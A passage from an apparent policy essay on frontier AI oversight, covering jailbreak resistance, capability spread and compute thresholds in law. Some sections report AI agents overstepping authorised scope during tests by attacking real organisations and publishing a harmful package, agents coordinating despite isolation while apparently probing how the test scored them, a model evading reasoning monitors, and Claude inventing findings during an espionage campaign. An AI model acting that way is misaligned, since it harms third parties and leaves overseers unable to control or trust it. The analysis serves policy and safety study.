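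Blocking 99% of requests also offers less protection than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore needs to notice when a user keeps making suspicious requests and ban the account. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits this has hurt it with customers.

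A model's safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had both become less resistant to jailbreaks, after which OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse. In December, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

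The same comparison tested whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as an email. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against the worst, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The user is the victim of these attacks, so a company that runs an open-weight model has good reason to add its own protection. This weakness is therefore easier to fix than the removal of safeguards by someone who wants to do harm.

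Despite this evidence, safeguards may still be useful. AISI argues that good protection on the most capable models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. Open-weight models tend to catch up with hosted ones within months, so the delay may be short, but hospitals and software companies could use even a few months to fix the most serious weaknesses.

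### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most serious publicly known failure of a hosted model's safeguards before 2026 was probably a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state had sponsored the attackers. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, but it sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, which made it less useful to the attackers.

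Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The safeguards meant to make the model refuse had failed, but monitoring allowed the company to stop the group's use of those accounts. Anthropic could not recover information the group had already taken or prevent the group from moving to another model.

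If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had records to examine. The victims' security teams might still have caught them, but nobody could have connected the intrusions by looking at the model's traffic. The case therefore supports the argument that a hosted model's safeguards can fail against a capable attacker, but that hosting still gives the developer a second chance to limit the damage. Most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

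### Harm during testing

During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own models were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A developer should have more control over a model during internal use than at any later stage, but OpenAI could not use that control while it did not know what its models were doing.

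METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident independently and published its findings in August. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 copies of its models as agents that could act on computers by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. No malicious user was involved, so safeguards designed to detect bad intentions in a user's request would have had nothing to detect.

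Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model were responsible. Mythos 5 also published a harmful software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

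A similar incident happened at AISI. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in early August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. The models misused it in a small number of runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October, it was ready to resume most of its testing.

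AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to find out whether a newer model would behave the same way. Another AI model simulated the whole test environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block these actions, so the public version should succeed less often. Testers often switch safeguards off, as AISI did again in December for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

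These incidents are the best evidence that rules should apply before public release. A law that began at release would not cover how to test models safely. It could even increase the danger, because if it required developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, more people would run capable models without safeguards, sometimes with access to the internet. A requirement to test should therefore come with a requirement to contain the test, for outside testers as well as developers.

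The incidents can justify only so much regulation. Computer intrusion is already illegal, and companies can already be liable for careless testing. None of the disclosed incidents came close to disrupting society on the scale that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. Secure test environments, live monitoring and prompt reports to the authorities would address most of what went wrong, and none of these requires a licence to train a model. *Trust but Verify* also recommends better reporting, and says California still needs to ensure its government gets enough information about serious incidents.

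### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The July intrusion also involved a model that exceeded its authorisation, but this time OpenAI's tests revealed the problem early enough to affect the release decision.

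Holding a model back disrupted users far less than withdrawing one would have, because nobody had started to rely on it. OpenAI lost a product launch while its competitors were releasing new models, which is better evidence of restraint than a general promise to be careful. But the decision was OpenAI's own, and a company under greater financial pressure might have released the model despite the same test results.

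Shelving a release does not by itself end a model's internal use, even if the company withheld the model because it is hard to control. Developers already treat internal use as something to account for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had been using the GPT-6.2 models internally under controls similar to those for outside customers.

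OpenAI supervises its models partly by monitoring the reasoning they write out while they work. The system card says that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. If models keep getting better at this, developers will need to rely more on restricting what a model can reach, such as the internet or other companies' systems, and less on noticing when it is about to misbehave.

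## How fast capabilities spread to others

A developer can monitor or withdraw only the copies of a model it runs. That control is less useful if someone else soon has a model with the same capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues called this the proliferation problem, and wrote in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. Open-weight models now usually catch up faster than that, though how much faster depends on what counts as catching up.

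### Four routes

The simplest route is open release. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware has the capability the same day.

Capabilities can spread through independent reproduction, in which another organisation trains its own model to at least the same level. Anderljung and colleagues observed that many leading models used simple algorithms and freely available data, so the technical barriers were often low. Money is a bigger barrier, although better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

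Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Someone with an account can distill a hosted model without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training a second model on the answers. The second model learns only from those answers, so it may lack abilities that the questions did not cover or that the first model refused to demonstrate.

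The last route is theft or a leak of the weights. Whoever obtains them has the trained model without paying to train it, possibly before the developer has added any safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues expected well-funded adversaries to make more sophisticated attempts as models became strategically important.

Rules for developers can affect some of these routes much more than others. A government can require developers to assess a model before publishing its weights, protect the weights well against theft, and monitor for accounts that harvest the model's answers. It can do little about independent reproduction, because a competitor may be in another country and may need nothing from the first developer except the knowledge that the capability is possible.

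### The examples given in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues listed five cases, shown here from fastest to slowest.

| First model | What followed | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which makes realistic pictures of faces | Nvidia, its developer, published it | None | Open release |
| LLaMA | Users posted the weights online | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built Alpaca | About 3 months | Distillation |
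| GPT-3 | DeepMind built Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months | Independent reproduction |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Researchers built and published OpenFold | About 2 years | Independent reproduction |

They warned that these examples were "not necessarily typical" and that some were harmless or beneficial. OpenFold, for instance, needed much less training data than AlphaFold 2 and ran much faster, which helped biologists. The list also contains only capabilities that did spread, so it shows that spread can be fast, but not how fast it usually is.

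The delays also measure different things. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind seems to have had Gopher by that December but did not announce it until December 2021. One rich competitor therefore apparently took seven months to catch up in private, though the public announcements were 19 months apart.

Alpaca is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests. Anderljung and colleagues noted that later research found that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities. Alpaca's cost of less than $600 also excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA and OpenAI spent on the model that supplied the answers.

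### Confirmed cases and suspicions

The LLaMA leak is well established, because the weights appeared in public and posting them broke Meta's terms. Researchers already had copies, so the leak didn't require breaking into Meta's servers. Alpaca is a confirmed case of distillation because its makers described what they did.

Distillation is much harder to prove when a company does not say how it trained its model. The developer of the original model may see a group of accounts asking suspiciously systematic questions, but it cannot see what a competitor does with the answers. Two models can also resemble each other for innocent reasons, because developers train on much of the same public text, including text generated by older models.

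AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading US models at attacking software. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is a hypothesis and does not show that Moonshot copied anyone's model. It is plausible, though, because if hosted models refuse to write attack code, another model cannot learn to write it from their answers. Safeguards would then slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as their use.

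Thefts of model weights could easily stay secret, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose them. The number of publicly known thefts is therefore a poor guide to how many have happened.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones in general ability by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and late May 2026.

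To measure the delay, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index each day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The delay was four months by this generous standard, and six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

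The average gap in 2026 was 8 points. The best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so 8 points is between six and seven months of progress, close to the stricter estimate.

Epoch AI's method also starts measuring the lag late, when the older model loses its lead rather than when it is released. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5 kept the top score until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the stricter version of the method would put Kimi K2.6 only five months behind.

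This probably explains why other figures look so different. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 spent a record time at the top of the organization's index. A model that matched it a year late could therefore still be close to the frontier. Epoch AI's averages are too short for someone preparing for a dangerous capability, who needs to know how long after its first appearance everyone else will have it.

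In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long cyberattack capabilities take to spread. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for older hosted models that performed about equally well. The tests included 70 separate cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. In October, Epoch AI published a similar comparison for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

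| Measurement | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

From its own tests, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for those it tested in 2025. But on The Last Ones, a test network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best at cyberattacks at the time. AISI gives less weight to results from these networks because it has only a few of them.

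GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026. The large jump in cyber capability came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. They may take longer to match a sudden improvement than they took to match gradual ones.

### Why an equal score may not mean equal ability

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Developers of hosted models also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index leaves out models with too few public results.

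The measured delay can vary greatly with the choice of test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest no delay, but GLM-5.3 trailed both models on a test of turning flaws into attacks, and its developer, Z.ai, published the scores itself. Barry's six to seven months seems a better estimate of how far behind GLM-5.3 is overall.

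Long tasks reveal differences between models that short tasks can miss. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the AI evaluation company Vals in which models attacked two simulated corporate systems. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder system, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

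CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest hosted US models. This gap may not protect anyone, however, because an attacker needs only enough ability to break into the chosen target, and many small organisations have weak defences. AISI also did little to improve the open-weight models' performance in its tests, so people who spend time adapting one may get better results than the tests indicate.

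### What it costs to use a copied capability

A capability spreads further when it is cheap to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeating an attempt helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step, so the lower price does not make DeepSeek's model 70 times as dangerous. The saving is real on tasks that both models solved every time, which cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5.

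Vals found a similar difference. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Vals's chief executive pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own systems. Small firms benefit most, because they could not pay specialists to do the testing.

Hardware is still an obstacle for a while, because the largest open-weight models usually need data-centre chips. Most people have to rent these, so the company that owns them could in principle refuse a suspicious customer. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. A capability may therefore reach well-equipped groups after about half a year and people with a good home computer some months later, after which no company is in a position to notice misuse.

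### Whether fast spread undermines the proposal

When capabilities spread fast, the case for early oversight is stronger, because a mistake about a model becomes harder to correct once others have the same capability. Fast spread also limits what oversight can achieve. If a government makes OpenAI and Anthropic restrict a dangerous capability, and a developer beyond its reach publishes a model with the same capability seven months later, the restriction has been effective for only those seven months.

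This case is realistic because the open-weight models in these tests come from Chinese companies, which US law does not bind in the way it binds OpenAI. Governments may also choose not to act where they could. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far. Strict rules for the leaders could also shorten their lead, since competitors keep working while a leader waits for permission.

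Developers not covered by the rules sometimes show restraint voluntarily. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A serious problem can be discovered in that time, but the rest of the world can rarely prepare for it so quickly.

Even if capabilities spread quickly, a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI argues, and they can use the leading developers' test results to work out what to prepare for. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that it may be prudent not to publish the weights of a model with potentially dangerous capabilities until someone has shown that safe release is possible. They compared this to security researchers keeping a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

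Rules for the most capable models should try to give defenders time to prepare before competitors develop the same capabilities. An early warning helps only if the developer notices the new capability, tells people who can act on it and gives them enough access to prepare. Rules could require developers to look for and report such capabilities, and encourage them to give defenders access. A licence system that simply kept the model off the market could waste this time, because defenders would have to wait while competitors caught up.

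Some defenders have used early access very well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win decisively, but that other organisations may have to set aside all other work to do the same.

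Mediafax also summarizes a paper on 13 large US companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. The paper estimates that the 13 disclosed about 120% more software flaws than before, or roughly 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. That estimate uses 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get access, as the comparison group. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose who got access, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company it chose. The smaller figure seems more trustworthy and would still be a considerable improvement.

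Defenders without special access can be worse off than attackers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted Claude models, but their safeguards mistook the work for an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but open release gives attackers the same model on the same day.

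### What a four-month lead would allow

How much a lead helps depends on how quickly people can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makers spend the first month finding and fixing the flaws that a new model can exploit. Owners then install the fixes, protecting a constant share of the remaining unprotected systems each month. The table shows the share of systems still exposed when an open-weight model with the same ability arrives.

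| Unprotected systems updated each month | Exposed after a 4-month lead | Exposed after a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, such as browsers that update themselves | 6% | Under 1% |
| 25%, such as ordinary office software | 42% | 18% |
| 5%, such as old hospital or factory equipment | 86% | 74% |

A four-month lead is enough to protect most systems that update automatically, but it leaves many ordinary systems exposed and hardly helps the slowest ones. Three more months would help ordinary systems the most, so rules that extend the lead even slightly could be worthwhile. For old hospital equipment, a government would do more good by paying to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

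Real conditions could be worse than the table shows. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and using that information is easier than finding the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. People who update slowly may therefore be in danger during the lead, even from a model well behind the frontier. To protect these users, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

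A wave of newly discovered software flaws can also overwhelm the people who have to respond. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of serious disclosures in October 2026, which some called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were strained. Lambert thinks this may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. But the flaws still have to be fixed before anyone is safer.

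A four-month lead usually leaves too little time to make a law. The EU's AI Act was already in draft in July 2023 and did not pass until 2024. Governments that want to use the lead therefore need most arrangements in place beforehand, including a duty on developers to report dangerous capabilities, a list of organisations that should get early access, and officials with authority to act.

Biological defences are harder still. In four months, companies that make DNA to order could add dangerous sequences to their screening, but a country could not count on developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber capabilities, so open-weight models could be further behind or less far behind in biology.

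Oversight during development can make the lead longer, because the warning can come before release. OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber capabilities more than three weeks before it released the model, so defenders who acted on the warning had that much longer to prepare. The extra time is useful when the lead is only four months, and a rule that applied only from release would not have secured it.

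## Where to draw the line around the class

Developers need to know before release whether the law covers their model, because dangerous capabilities can reach open-weight models within months. Anderljung and colleagues described frontier models as ones that "could possess dangerous capabilities". That states the purpose of the class, but a company's lawyer cannot use it to determine whether a planned training run would be covered. Legislators need a measurable proxy for danger, and so far they have mostly chosen training compute.

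### What a definition has to do

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers three practical tests for any proposed measure. California's governor asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI.

The first criterion for choosing a threshold is how early a developer can know whether its model falls in the class. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. A law cannot sensibly regulate how a developer handles training data if the developer learns a year after training ended that the law applies.

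A measure should also be easy to calculate by a method that people agree on, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI policy in New York that left companies to decide whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which nobody can tell whether a silent company is exempt or ignoring the law.

A line can miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, and moving it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Some error is unavoidable because danger rises gradually and a legal line is sharp. US law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to extra scrutiny, although a bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. People accept this because assets are a reasonable guide to how much damage a bank's failure would do. It is much less clear whether compute is as good a guide to how dangerous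 a model is.

### Six possible measures

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Whether outsiders can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Partly, through whoever owns the chips | Misses capable models that needed little compute |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | With difficulty, since it depends on prices and accounting | Misses more models as compute gets cheaper |
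| Measured capability | After training | Yes, with access to the model | Misses abilities that the tests do not reveal |
| Number of users | After release | Partly for hosted models, hardly at all for open-weight ones | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Developer size | Before training | Usually, from company accounts | Misses small developers of powerful models |
| Distance behind the best model | After training | Yes, if the tests are reliable | Drops dangerous models as they age |

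The measures that developers know earliest are also the least direct indicators of danger. Measured capability is the most direct of the six, and Bommasani and colleagues consider it promising for rules about misuse. But someone has to decide which tests to trust, and a developer that tested its models poorly would fall outside the class. OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own thresholds, so a legislature could not simply adopt "High" or "CB-1" as the line.

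Defining the class by number of users makes sense if the worry is that a fault in one widely used model could cause failures in many places, but it makes little sense for biological weapons, where one user could be enough to cause harm.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on general measures of developer size, such as head count, even though a size test appeals to anyone who wants to protect start-ups. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures. A size test could also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

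The last measure comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

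This definition would cover some models that a compute threshold might miss. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the model slightly outscored GPT-5, which was then eight months old. That put Kimi K2.6 well within a year of the frontier, regardless of how much compute Moonshot had used.

However, the class would change size for reasons unrelated to danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that if progress slowed, very few systems would remain in scope. The best score of a year ago would then be close to today's, so a model would have to be almost as good as the leader to qualify. The class would grow again if competitors kept improving while the leader did not. Rapid progress would bring more systems into the class, but it would also remove old models quickly. A model that could help attack a power grid this year could still do so once it was 13 months behind the leader and no longer in the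 class.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They say the choice of threshold makes little difference to their auditing proposal. That is reasonable for voluntary audits, but the choice matters more for a law with penalties.

### The wording of the current laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevents a developer from doing some of its arithmetic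 in whole numbers and leaving it out of the total.

The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model can therefore enter the class during post-training. The Act also places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", a smaller group whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

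New York now draws the same line as California, but it did not at first. According to JD Supra, the original version of the state's RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation if the compute cost more than $5 million. It counted a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). It replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and removed distilled models from the definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended act repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

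The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but training compute creates only a presumption that a model qualifies. Under Article 51, in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

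| Law | Compute line | Other criteria | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The Commission can designate other models | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | A state department recommends updates every year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | A state office can recommend updates every year from 2028 |

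The EU's line is ten times lower, but a model just above it may be able to leave the class if its developer can overcome the presumption. California and New York provide no such exception. Their definitions also don't let officials add a dangerous model that needed less compute. California's legislature acknowledged this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require another law.

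### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate pre-training compute with a standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training a neural network takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

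Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model is therefore at almost four times the EU's threshold and well below California's. Meta could have calculated this before training, because it chose both the network's size and the number of training tokens. A network of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

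Parameter count alone would be a poor substitute for compute, because many newer models, called sparse models, use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them at a time would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens. It would have more than twice as many parameters as Meta's model and still be below the EU's line.

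The formula covers only pre-training, so a developer has to add the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That compute is harder to plan, since a company may continue post-training for as long as the model keeps improving. If Meta's model had gone through another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would have reached California's threshold long after the original run. A developer close to the threshold may therefore not know at the start whether its model will cross it, although most developers will be far enough above or below that this won't matter.

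Outsiders have more trouble with the calculation because they often know neither number. Although compute is easier to verify than most alternatives, Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing schemes depend on developers' own figures and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies keep useful billing records, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. But those records don't cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company can see all of a training run that a customer has split among several.

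### How a fixed line goes out of date

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, the time until it has fallen tenfold is

12 ÷ log10(r) months.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, which is California's threshold. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could reach the same capability with 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
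|---|---|
| 3 times | About 25 months |
| 6 times | About 15 months |
| 16 times | About 10 months |

The lowest rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from five to 14 months. At five months, the compute needed would fall 5.3-fold a year, so the 6-fold rate is just outside the interval. At 14 months, a tenfold fall would take nearly four years. The 16-fold rate means halving every three months, which is far outside the interval and is best treated as a stress test.

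None of these rates measures a dangerous capability. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed to find software flaws might fall faster or slower than the compute needed for that. Their estimate also covers only the period before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Techniques applied after training can erode a compute threshold faster. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as at least a fivefold increase in training compute would. With such a technique, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

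The line also goes out of date in the opposite direction. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 20 months, so a line that only the leading companies crossed when legislators drew it soon covers companies well behind them.

If the class should contain only the leading models, the compute threshold has to rise as training runs grow, but if it should contain every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems, whereas Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula. Better measurements of efficiency will not settle this disagreement,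 because it is about the purpose of the class.

### The argument over Europe's number

Most of the pressure in the EU has been to raise the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising it and wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues proposed moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

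The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

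There is a good case that legislators set the line too low in 2023. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the line, yet Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of that time could severely threaten public safety. A definition that covers GPT-4 and similar models will therefore cover many that pose no such threat.

As training becomes more efficient, dangerous capabilities may require less compute, so a fixed threshold can look outdated beside the largest new models and still be in a sensible place for safety. Suppose severe danger began at 10^26 FLOP in July 2023, the figure Anderljung and colleagues used as an example, and the compute needed then fell threefold a year. Danger would have begun at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by about August 2025. That threshold, left unchanged, would have been too low at first, about right after two years, and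 too high by now. The starting assumption may well be wrong, so the Commission cannot use this calculation to choose a number.

The Act allows the threshold to be raised or lowered. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. Wanting to spare local companies may be legitimate, but lighter duties for low-risk models would do this better than a threshold that also exempts dangerous ones.

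### Capability without the compute

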